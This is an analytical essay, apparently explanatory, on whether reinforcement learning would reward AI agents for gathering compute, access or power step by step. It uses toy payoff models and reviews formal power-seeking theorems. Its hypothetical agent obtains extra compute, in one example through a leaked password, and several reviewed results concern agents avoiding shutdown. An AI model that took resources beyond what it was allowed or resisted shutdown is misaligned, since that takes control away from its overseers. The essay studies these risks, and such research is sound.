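# Does instrumental resource acquisition pay off step by step, or only at the end?

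## Reinforcement learning, instrumental goals and the question of payoffs

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions, a scoring rule rewards some of the results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. AI safety researchers have long worried that systems trained for ordinary goals will also come to gather money, computing power, access or influence, because these help with almost any goal. Whether training can produce that habit depends partly on whether each unit of a resource raises the reward a little, or resources raise it only once a long plan is complete.

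Suppose an agent receives a specification and a fixed allowance of computing time, and hands in a program. Its reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so computing time itself earns no reward. But before writing any code, the agent could get more computing time, for example by filing a request with an administrator or using a password that someone left in a file. It could then run the tests more often and throw away more bad drafts.

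This would become a habit only if some of the agent's attempts included the detour and those attempts ended in reward more often than the rest. If the agent never files a request, training has nothing to reinforce. Even an agent that files plenty of requests across many attempts won't learn to favour them if one extra hour makes no difference to the tests. A hundred hours might make a difference, but the agent may never make enough requests in one attempt to get that many.

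### How a reward changes behaviour

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. When it ends, a reward function scores it, and training adjusts the network.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts the method with the imitation training that usually comes before it. In imitation training the model learns to reproduce someone else's examples, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own graded attempts. It can therefore find by chance a strategy that no example contained, such as an extra checking step, and the update will strengthen that strategy if it scores better. However, training can favour only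 what the reward function scores as good.

A *policy gradient* method does the strengthening by making actions more likely when they came with higher than usual reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents one of the earliest, REINFORCE, which raises the log-probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers it for actions that led to low ones. (The return is the total reward, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less.) With the usual refinement of subtracting an average, the rule for one choice is:

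change in the network's weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient is the direction in which moving the weights makes this action more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that when the number multiplying the gradient is negative, the weights move the opposite way and the action becomes less likely.

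Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software agent makes a single choice, whether to request more computing time before it starts, and that a single weight, the logarithm of the odds of making the request, controls that choice. The agent currently makes the request in 10% of episodes. Its programs pass 50% of the time with the extra computing time and 20% of the time without it, so the average reward is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. If the agent makes the request in the next episode and the program passes, the reward of 1 is 0.77 above average. With a step size of 0.5, the weight goes up by 0.5 × 0.77 × 0.9, or about 0.35, where 0.9 is the gradient (one minus the current probability of a request). The chance of a request rises from 10% to about 13.6%. If the program had failed, the chance would have dropped to about 9.1%.

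One episode is weak evidence, because the program might have passed anyway. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats this noise as the central difficulty of policy gradients. The noise is also the reason for subtracting an average. Over many episodes luck cancels out, and the average push on the weight per episode is the step size × 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2). So the push depends on how often the policy makes the request and how much the request adds to the chance of success, and it is zero if either of these is zero.

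*Exploration* means trying actions that the policy does not already favour. In the example, it happens only by chance, because the agent's policy is random enough to make a request one time in ten. Exploration is harder when reward is *sparse*, meaning rare and typically given only for final success. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a paper on learning in simulated environments, uses the simplest version, a reward of 1 for reaching a success state and 0 everywhere else. The software agent's reward has the same form, as does the reward in much language model training. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), typically only the final answer receives a signal, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent must then happen on a rare, coherent sequence of many steps before it can learn much. If training almost never samples a rewarding strategy, and the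 agent fails to learn it for that reason, the strategy lies behind an *exploration barrier*.

### Useful to have, likely to be learned

Instrumental resource acquisition is gaining money, compute, access or influence because it helps with some other goal. The worry about it began with arguments about AI systems in general, not about a particular training method. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including resource acquisition, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is chess. Space, time, energy and matter would all help with that goal, so without careful design the robot would try to take them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds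 that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom argued that an agent may often find acquiring resources not worthwhile if it has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful. Competition from equally powerful agents also complicates the matter. But if an agent can acquire more resources without giving anything up, even a modest goal can support endless acquisition. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck that it has 32.

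*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes two claims that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, since other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Neither claim establishes how much power an agent would pursue, since most people want a salary, for example, but very few want to control the world.

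Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the thesis and finds at least an element of truth in it. But Tarsney also shows that the thesis can fail to yield predictions, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. The thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

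What an agent learns to do in training can also differ from what it would have reason to pursue. Bostrom's agent seeks resources because it recognises that they would help, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be likelier to recognise this. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) likewise ties the incentive to gain power to agents that plan using models of the world. But a policy in reinforcement learning need not reason about resources, and may request computing time because earlier requests were followed by reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to emphasise that reward reinforces whatever computations were running when the agent did the rewarded thing, and that the agent need not seek reward at all.

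Much of the formal work addresses the "useful to have" side of this gap. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and proves its results for *optimal* policies, which collect as much reward as the situation allows. The proofs assume such a policy, so the problem of finding it through exploration doesn't arise. The paper leaves the extension to learned policies for future work. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) takes up part of that extension and argues that, under some assumptions, the incentives are still likely to hold after training. Its proof relies on changing the rewards for being shut down and for continuing to run, while leaving every reward the agent received in training the same. The argument therefore concerns new situations and doesn't require the agent to have practised seeking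 power.

### The argument in five steps

Someone who doubts that training will produce power-seeking can appeal to the exploration barrier, and someone who expects power-seeking can reply that resources pay as they come in. Both are using the same argument:

1. Training reinforces only behaviour that the policy tries and that earns reward.
2. A policy rarely produces a long strategy whole by chance.
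3. If the parts of a strategy earn reward, the policy learns the parts in turn.
4. Gathering resources does, or does not, earn reward in parts.
5. So exploration barriers do not, or do, hold back power-seeking.

The possibilities diverge at step 4. Suppose each extra hour of computing time raises the software agent's chance of passing the tests by one percentage point, after allowing for the effort of getting that hour. That is an *incremental payoff*. If the chance stays the same until the agent has a hundred hours and then jumps, the payoff is *all-or-nothing*. A worse case is an *initial loss*, in which the first few requests use up time the agent needed for coding and leave it with less reward than if it had made none.

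Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, came close to the pessimistic branch, on which the barrier holds. They used the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game with sparse rewards. DQN, a game-playing algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to train policies that leave the game's first room. Changing the rewards in the other rooms therefore has no effect, because a reward the agent never reaches "can never causally affect the learned policy". Turner and Tadepalli argued that real-world agents of that time were not dangerous because weak exploration kept them from learning action sequences as complex as resisting their designers would require. They expected better algorithms to remove this limitation.

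That reasoning treats a power-seeking strategy as a single long sequence, which an agent either can or cannot learn. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) instead note that many real-world tasks require the agent to acquire resources, so training on such tasks could repeatedly reinforce acquiring resources until it becomes a goal in its own right. They compare it with the human desire for social approval, which evolved because it went along with having descendants. On this account, the agent does not need a long plan to succeed by luck, because small acquisitions are part of the ordinary tasks it is rewarded for.

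Neither picture settles step 4, and the other steps need testing too.

Step 1 comes close to describing the update rule, but the word "only" makes it a strong claim. Reinforcing one behaviour alters a network that produces many others, so an agent rewarded for small acquisitions might attempt large ones that it never practised. The test of this step is whether learning to make small gains leads to seeking large ones. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) raise a related doubt in the opposite direction, that training against automatic checkers of mathematics and code may narrow a model towards the reasoning those checkers reward, without creating open-ended pressure towards power.

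Step 2 requires calculating how quickly the chance of complete success falls as a strategy gets longer. That calculation assumes a learner that starts from near-random behaviour. A language model is trained on text about budgets, cloud accounts and office politics before its first episode, so experiments also need to test whether a model that has already learned a strategy faces this barrier at all.

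Step 3 depends on how well partial credit (reward for completing part of a task) helps a learner get started, and on whether easier tasks or learned predictions of future reward can serve the same purpose when completing the parts earns no reward. Experiments with games and evolving computer programs are relevant here because an experimenter can reward the intermediate stages or leave them unrewarded and see what the learner does.

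Step 4 needs an exact definition of what it means for part of a resource to be useful, and then a comparison of different resources. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. For example, an extra hour of computing time may help a little, but half a password gives no access.

Step 5 can fail even if the first four hold. An incremental payoff makes resource acquisition easier to learn only if the policy sometimes tries the first small acquisition. It leads to large-scale power-seeking only if the gains continue as the acquisitions grow, or if the habit carries over to cases where training never rewarded it. An all-or-nothing payoff holds an agent back only if the agent can't arrive at the strategy another way, such as by planning it in advance or already knowing it from text.

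## What it means for part of a resource to pay

An hour of computing time could pay the software agent in four senses:

- It could bring reward at once. This would happen if the scoring rule gave a tenth of a point for every hour the agent held.
- It could raise the chance of reward later. The hour earns nothing in itself, but the agent runs more tests and its program passes more often.
- It could widen the agent's options. With an extra hour the agent could run a slow, thorough search for bugs, whether or not it ever does.
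- It could raise a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation. A second neural network might predict 0.2 before the agent gets the hour and 0.5 afterwards.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a similar gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the nearest match here is a higher chance of later reward.

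Only immediate reward and a higher chance of later reward affect a policy gradient directly. As with the request for computing time, the push towards acquiring a unit depends on how often the policy acquires it and how much that adds to the average reward. Both kinds of reward count towards that average, but an option does so only if the policy uses it. If the agent never runs the slow search, being able to run it adds nothing to the average, and the time spent on the request probably lowers it. Some training methods replace part of the observed reward with a value estimate, but that estimate has to be learned from earlier rewards.

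### The shape of the payoff

Let V(n) be the agent's average total reward in episodes where it acquires n units and otherwise follows its current policy. Any time or effort that the units cost counts against V(n). The three cases then have exact definitions:

- The payoff is incremental over a range if V(n + 1) is greater than V(n) for every n in that range.
- It is all-or-nothing if V(n) equals V(0) for every n below some threshold and jumps at the threshold.
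- There is an initial loss if V(n) is less than V(0) for some amount smaller than the amount that eventually pays.

A perfectly flat stretch requires partial units that cost nothing. Most real thresholds therefore involve at least a slight initial loss.

The gross benefit can rise in several ways as an agent gets more of a resource. Suppose the software agent's program has one bug, equally likely to be in any of five files, and the agent can check one file per hour. Each hour then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of passing, so the benefit is linear. If the agent instead writes a fresh draft each hour, each with a 20% chance of passing, and keeps any draft that passes, the returns are diminishing, because a later draft matters only if all the earlier ones failed.

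The payoff accelerates if three modules must all work and each hour of testing adds 20 percentage points to the chance that any given module works. If the agent instead needs a five-hour search that produces nothing until it finishes, the payoff has a threshold at five hours.

| Hours | Linear | Diminishing | Accelerating | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 0% |
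| 2 | 40% | 36% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 48.8% | 21.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 59.0% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 67.2% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose each hour reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, the equivalent of 10 percentage points. On the linear curve, every hour still brings a net gain. On the diminishing curve, the fifth hour adds only 8.2 points, so the agent does best by stopping at four. On the accelerating curve, every hour helps, but the agent starts with a net loss. It is 9.2 points worse off after one hour than after none, and still 8.4 points behind after three. It comes out ahead only after the fourth, by 11.2 points.

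Whether a resource pays off incrementally depends on the task and on what must be given up to get the resource, as well as on the resource itself. How the payoff changes with each added unit also affects how far a habit of acquiring the resource is likely to grow. When each unit adds less than the last, the incentive is strongest for the first unit and may then disappear. When each unit adds more than the last, the incentive is weak at first but increases as holdings grow.

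### When a threshold becomes a slope

A task with a strict threshold can still have an incremental payoff. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 if it ends up with at least 10 units and 0 otherwise. Its holdings are normally distributed across episodes with a standard deviation of 3, and training can shift the average.

An agent that averages 4 units must land at least two standard deviations above its average to succeed, which happens in 2.3% of episodes. If it averages 7, it needs to land only one standard deviation above, and it succeeds in 15.9%. No episode earns partial credit, but a policy gradient follows the average reward over many episodes, which rises with each added unit. Raising the average from 4 to 5 units adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate, from 5 to 6 adds 4.3, and from 6 to 7 adds 6.8. If each added unit also reduced the average reward by the equivalent of 3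 percentage points, the first of these steps would be a small net loss and the other two would be net gains.

If the standard deviation is only 0.5, both chances are practically zero. An average of 7 is six standard deviations short of the target, so the agent would succeed about once in a billion episodes. It would have to raise its average to 9 to succeed as often as it did with an average of 4 and the wider spread.

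The variation can come from the agent's own random choices or from luck in its surroundings. Differences between tasks can have much the same effect. If a third of the training tasks require 2 hours of computing time, a third require 5 and a third require 10, an agent that always gets 2 hours passes a third of them, and one that always gets 5 passes two thirds. The pass rate across the training set rises in steps, even though each task has a single threshold. A designer who looks at one task at a time could easily mistake this incremental payoff for an all-or-nothing one.

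### What half a tool is worth

The tradeoff in acquiring a resource is easiest to see when the agent gives up working time to get it. Suppose an episode lasts 40 steps and the agent earns a reward of 1 per step of work. It can spend 5 steps getting a tool that raises its output by 20%. It then works for 35 steps at 1.2 per step and earns 42 instead of 40, so the tool is worth getting.

Getting the tool raises the agent's total only slightly, and only because the episode is long enough. In a 30-step episode the agent would break even, and in a 20-step episode it would earn 18 instead of the 20 it would earn without the tool. In the 40-step episode, an agent that works for more than 10 steps before starting to get the tool also has too few steps left to benefit, and ends up with less than the 40 it would earn without it.

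Now suppose the tool comes in two halves that take 5 steps each to acquire. Half a tool is useless, but the whole tool raises output by 40%. An agent that gets both halves works for 30 steps at 1.4 per step and again produces 42. An agent that gets only one half works for 35 steps at the ordinary rate and produces 35. The complete strategy yields the same total as before, but getting only the first half now leaves the agent 5 below the 40 it would have produced without acquiring anything.

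The effect on learning depends on how reliably the agent finishes. Suppose it can get the second half only after the first, and once it has the first, it gets the second with probability q. Starting then earns 35 + 7q on average and not starting earns 40, so starting earns more only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the agent finishes 10% of the time, starting earns an average of 35.7, so training makes starting less common.

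But whenever the agent holds the first half, getting the second raises its total from 35 to 42, and training makes finishing more common. The agent may learn to finish reliably enough that getting the first half becomes worthwhile, or it may stop getting the first half before then.

An agent that planned ahead would compare 42 with 40 and get both halves. Most of the formal work on power-seeking is about such agents.

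### Power as a set of options

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow from a given point produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, the agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility (the average of how much it values each possible outcome, weighted by probability). Its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences is ruled out except complete indifference, which has probability zero.

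Under Tarsney's simplest power relation, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other, but it isn't certain to, because it may have no interest in the extra lotteries.

*Interiority* is more demanding because it requires the smaller set to lie entirely inside the larger one, away from its edges, so that the better position expands what the agent can achieve in every direction. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of three outcomes with 60% probability, with the other two sharing the remainder equally, and a new resource raises the 60% to 70%. The agent is now better off whichever outcome it likes best. An agent with random goals chooses the better position with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources like money,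 energy and computing power give this kind of advantage, but concedes that it takes a good deal of idealisation to think they help with *any* goal.

These relations belong to the third sense of "pays", a wider set of options, and they treat partial resources differently from a policy gradient. Half a password adds nothing to an agent's set of lotteries if the agent could never get the other half. If it could, the set includes every lottery it could reach by completing the password and using it, and those lotteries count in full even if the agent's current policy would complete the password only one time in a thousand.

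Inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore also considers versions that compare the sets after swapping the labels on the outcomes, so that it doesn't matter which particular outcomes the agent can influence. These versions cover more cases but yield weaker predictions. With relabelled inclusion, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and with relabelled interiority it is strictly more likely to, though not certain.

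No such relation can rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves this *incompleteness* result with a choice between two abilities when there are ten possible outcomes. One ability lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the ability to rule out an outcome, because this guarantees it a good result, while the ability to boost an outcome gives it only a 91.7% chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to boost it, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11.1%. We can't say which ability a random agent would pick without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

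This difficulty mostly disappears with *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may be relatively uninformative about how agents behave in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope to get close to absolute power. The theory is therefore more informative about the far end of the payoff curve than about the small acquisitions that a learner would have to make first.

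### The cost of getting there

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue, but Gallow's reason is what the agent must give up or risk to acquire resources. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time is worth more to Gallow than the money and the attempt might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first if this kept the customer waiting.

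If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is trivially useful, but Gallow points out that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. It doesn't help to reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

Gallow also models an agent with random desires, and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Part of the disagreement with Tarsney comes from how they each describe outcomes. Gallow's outcomes include the choice that led to them, so an agent might dislike having seized the computer. Two different acts then never lead to the same outcome, and one act's set of lotteries can never include the other's.

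Tarsney accepts that if agents had preferences about their own actions, no convergent goal would be certain. But if nothing is known about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still tend to pursue such goals.

Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one per day, and can take only one. If its desires for the prizes are independent and equally distributed, the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so it will usually wait.

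However, a bias towards later choices is different from a bias towards resources or even survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

Tarsney responds to the objection about costs by arguing that the results on inclusion and interiority do have implications for them. If a position is better in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't wholly indifferent will accept *some* cost or risk to reach it. In the example with three outcomes, suppose the agent values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. The resource raises the agent's expected utility from 0.7 to 0.775, so the agent would accept up to a 9.7% risk of the worst outcome to get it.

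This is a fair reply to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't establish whether a particular acquisition is worth what the agent gives up for it. A tool that takes 5 of 40 steps to get has to raise output per step by more than 14.3% to be worth getting. If it raised output by only 10%, it would help any agent that already had it, but an agent that spent the 5 steps getting it would produce less in total. In reinforcement learning, this part of Gallow's objection can be measured, because V(n) already includes the reward lost while acquiring the resource.

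### What the power-seeking theorems establish

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions. An agent allocates resources among the regions, acts in each, and tries to reach the final state it values most. A *cheap lunch* is a plan within a region that may need some resources to start but eventually recovers them and yields new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but later returns it.

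They prove that an agent with no preferences about a region loses nothing by taking a compatible cheap lunch there. If the resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The second result also holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

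In their illustration, the Bit Universe, the agent wants to set as many bits as possible to 1. Destroying a bit gives it one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. If the agent doesn't care about one region, and the others contain enough zeros, every optimal strategy destroys all or all but one of the bits in that region. Energy here has an incremental payoff, since each unit lets the agent change one more 0 to a 1. But the theorems also apply if the resources are useless until the agent has the last of them, because an optimal agent finds the whole plan anyway.

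Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising because an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly. For agents that do care, the theorems describe a trade-off between regions, and the outcome depends on the weight the agent is given for each region. If the designers put a high weight on the region where people live, then by the same mathematics the agent moves resources *into* it.

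*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each state has a reward. It defines the power of a state as the reward an optimal policy could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, after removing the reward of the starting state and rescaling. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one forever, the power of the starting state is 2/3, and with n such states to choose from, it is n/(n + 1). Each additional option therefore adds less power than the one before, with the second adding 0.17 and the tenth less than 0.01.

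The paper's main theorems compare a reward function with all the others made by rearranging the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either enter state A for good or go to a junction that leads to B or C. If the three states have different rewards, those rewards can be arranged in six ways. The junction is the better choice in four of them, because A has the highest reward in only two.

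*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that keeping more options open is optimal for at least half of the arrangements of rewards across states, provided the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. A shutdown state usually offers no further options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. The paper only conjectures that optimal policies would also accumulate resources, and it includes an example where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

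Krakovna and Kramar take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random. They then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal favours shutting down, they can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The resulting goal fits the training equally well but favours carrying on. If there are n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine states at least 90% do.

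The proof requires, among other things, that the agent gives enough weight to future reward and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. It also assumes that the agent has learned to pursue a goal competently, so it doesn't show how hard the behaviour was to find.

Thorstad returned to these arguments in 2026 with three criticisms of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The first is that its theorems concern avoiding shutdown and preserving options, and that conclusions about disempowering humanity require more argument.

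The second is that the threat may be easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Someone could object that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with that objection, but it also undermines the original argument, which relied on counting states.

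The third criticism is that most rearrangements of an agent's values may be ones it could not easily have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, but it doesn't follow that these values could easily have been reversed. The model contains no learning or training environment, so it gives no reason to treat the rearrangements as equally likely.

Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this criticism by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still assume these goals are all equally likely. The criticism also applies to resources. Counting the goals that computing time would serve gives only weak evidence about which goals or habits a particular course of training will produce.

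### Optimal policies and learned policies

Even if none of these criticisms applied to the theorems, results about optimal policies would not show which policies training finds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model shows what an agent would do if it could work out how, and that it may have little bearing on the strategies a limited algorithm will discover.

Whether half of the two-part tool pays off depends on the rest of the agent's policy. An optimal policy gets both halves, but training teaches a learner that rarely gets both to avoid the tool, even though the task, the tool and the rewards are the same. If the tool came in one piece, both agents would have a reason to get it, although the change wouldn't benefit the optimal policy.

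The mismatch can also go the other way. An agent that learned to get the one-piece tool in 40-step episodes may keep getting it in 20-step episodes and earn 18, although the optimal policy there is to skip the tool and earn 20.

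## Why a reward only at the end can leave a strategy undiscovered

The two-part tool takes only two steps, so even an agent that acts at random sometimes gets both halves. A longer all-or-nothing strategy is much harder to find by luck, because every extra step multiplies the odds against it. The standard toy example is the *combination lock*, a chain of H choices. At each choice, one action leads to the next choice and any other action leads to a dead end. The agent earns a reward only for completing the whole chain.

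### Random and systematic search

In a hypothetical case, the software agent can get extra computing time only by completing a six-step request. Each step has ten options, such as ten forms or ten approvers, and only one is right. A wrong choice ends the request, and without the extra time the program always fails its tests. The reward is 1 if the agent gets all six steps right and 0 otherwise.

An agent that chooses at random has a 0.1 chance of getting each step right, so it completes all six steps in one episode out of a million on average. After a million episodes, there is still a 37% chance that it has never succeeded. A seventh step would raise the average wait to ten million episodes, so the agent would need ten times as much training for the same chance of success.

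*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyzes the general case of a lock that opens only after H correct actions, with two actions to choose from at each step. A method that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess the whole sequence at once. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^H, so the number of episodes needed grows at least as fast as 2^H. When H is 20, the sequence is about as hard to guess as the agent's six-step request.

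*Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992) distinguished this kind of *undirected* exploration from *directed* exploration. Technion's lecture notes, *Efficient Exploration*, give examples of both. Undirected methods include choosing actions at random and *epsilon-greedy* exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally a random one. Directed methods use a more global view of the problem, for example by sending the agent to the situation it has visited least.

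Directed exploration can avoid the exponential wait because the agent can learn from each failed attempt which choice ended it. If the software agent keeps a list of the choices that ended its request and never repeats them, it can fail at most nine times at each step, or 54 times in all. It therefore needs at most 55 episodes to succeed, and 28 on average. With A options at each step, it needs at most H × (A − 1) + 1 episodes, compared with an average of A^H for random guessing. This works only if the agent can tell how far it got and a choice that failed once always fails.

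How quickly Q-learning learns can depend on how it explores. The algorithm keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) note that with epsilon-greedy exploration it can take exponentially many episodes to learn if the estimates start at zero. Their version starts every estimate at the highest possible value and adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action, so an action looks promising until the agent has tried it enough to estimate its value more accurately. They prove that the total reward lost while learning grows only polynomially with the number of situations, actions and steps.

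This guarantee applies when the agent can list the possible situations and recognise when it returns to one. That is easy in a small lock, but a language model's situation includes all the text so far, which rarely repeats exactly.

### How hard training pushes on the first step

An ordinary policy gradient method explores by sampling from its current policy, so its exploration is undirected. Give the software agent one weight for each step, equal to the log-odds of choosing correctly there. If p₁ is the chance of getting the first step right, p₂ the chance for the second and so on, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the first weight is:

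(1 − p₁) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

With every chance at 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000009.

That number is an average over many episodes. Almost every episode leaves the weights practically unchanged, and about one in a million changes them a lot. With the step size of 0.5 used earlier, one success would raise the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 14.8%. The average wait for another success would then fall from about a million episodes to about 94,000, so most of the training time is spent waiting for the first one.

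Now suppose each completed step earns a sixth of the reward. The gradient on the first weight becomes:

(1 − p₁) × (p₁ + p₁p₂ + … + p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆) / 6

This comes to about 0.017, roughly 18,500 times as large as before. The agent can now learn that its first choice was right without completing the request.

The later steps have much smaller gradients at first, about 0.0017 for the second step and only 0.00000015 for the sixth. The sixth step's gradient is even smaller than when the whole reward comes at the end. But as the agent becomes reliable at the first step, the gradient on the second rises to about 0.017, and the agent can learn the steps in order.

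Starting with a stronger agent can also make the strategy learnable, even without partial credit. If the agent gets each step right 70% of the time and is rewarded only for full success, it completes all six steps in 0.7^6, or about 12%, of episodes. It takes 8.5 episodes on average to succeed for the first time, and has a 71% chance of succeeding within ten. The gradient on the first step is 0.035, about twice the weaker agent's gradient with partial credit. Partial credit would raise the stronger agent's gradient to 0.10, only about three times as much.

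Both agents face the same all-or-nothing payoff, but only the weaker one faces an exploration barrier, so the barrier depends on both the payoff and the starting policy. It rises steeply as the starting policy gets worse. The average wait for a first success is 64 episodes when the agent has a 50% chance of getting each step right, and about 1,370 when the chance is 30%.

### Exact gradients on long chains

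The gradient of 0.0000009 points in the right direction, but even a learner with enough computing power to calculate it precisely would gain little by following it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that on long chains even the exact gradient is too small to be of much use.

Their chain has H + 2 states and four actions, with a reward only at the far end. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The proof assumes that these probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1, that the correct action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by H/(H + 1). The gradient's size is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), even though the policy falls short of the best one by at least (H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H.

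The same bound applies to higher derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes, up to order H/(40 log(2H)) − 1. Taken literally, that condition means the result covers even the first derivative only if H is at least about 560. With H = 600, the gradient is smaller than 10^−71, while the policy falls short by about 75 units of reward. The six-step request is far too short for this theorem to apply, so only the direct calculation above shows that its gradient is tiny.

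A small gradient can therefore mean that a policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never reaches the reward, and the gradient alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Optimisation theory has methods for escaping flat regions, but its results don't directly guarantee success when the policy almost never reaches the reward, because the higher derivatives are tiny too. If the learner estimates the gradient from samples, its estimate in this case will almost always be exactly zero.

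Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues stress that this limit applies to methods that look for a policy with a small gradient. Directed methods, however, solve the same chain with a polynomial number of samples. The researchers also prove that a policy gradient method can find a nearly optimal policy if training episodes start from a wide enough range of states. For example, the software agent would succeed in 10% of the episodes that began with five of its six steps already done.

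### When the correct steps cost something

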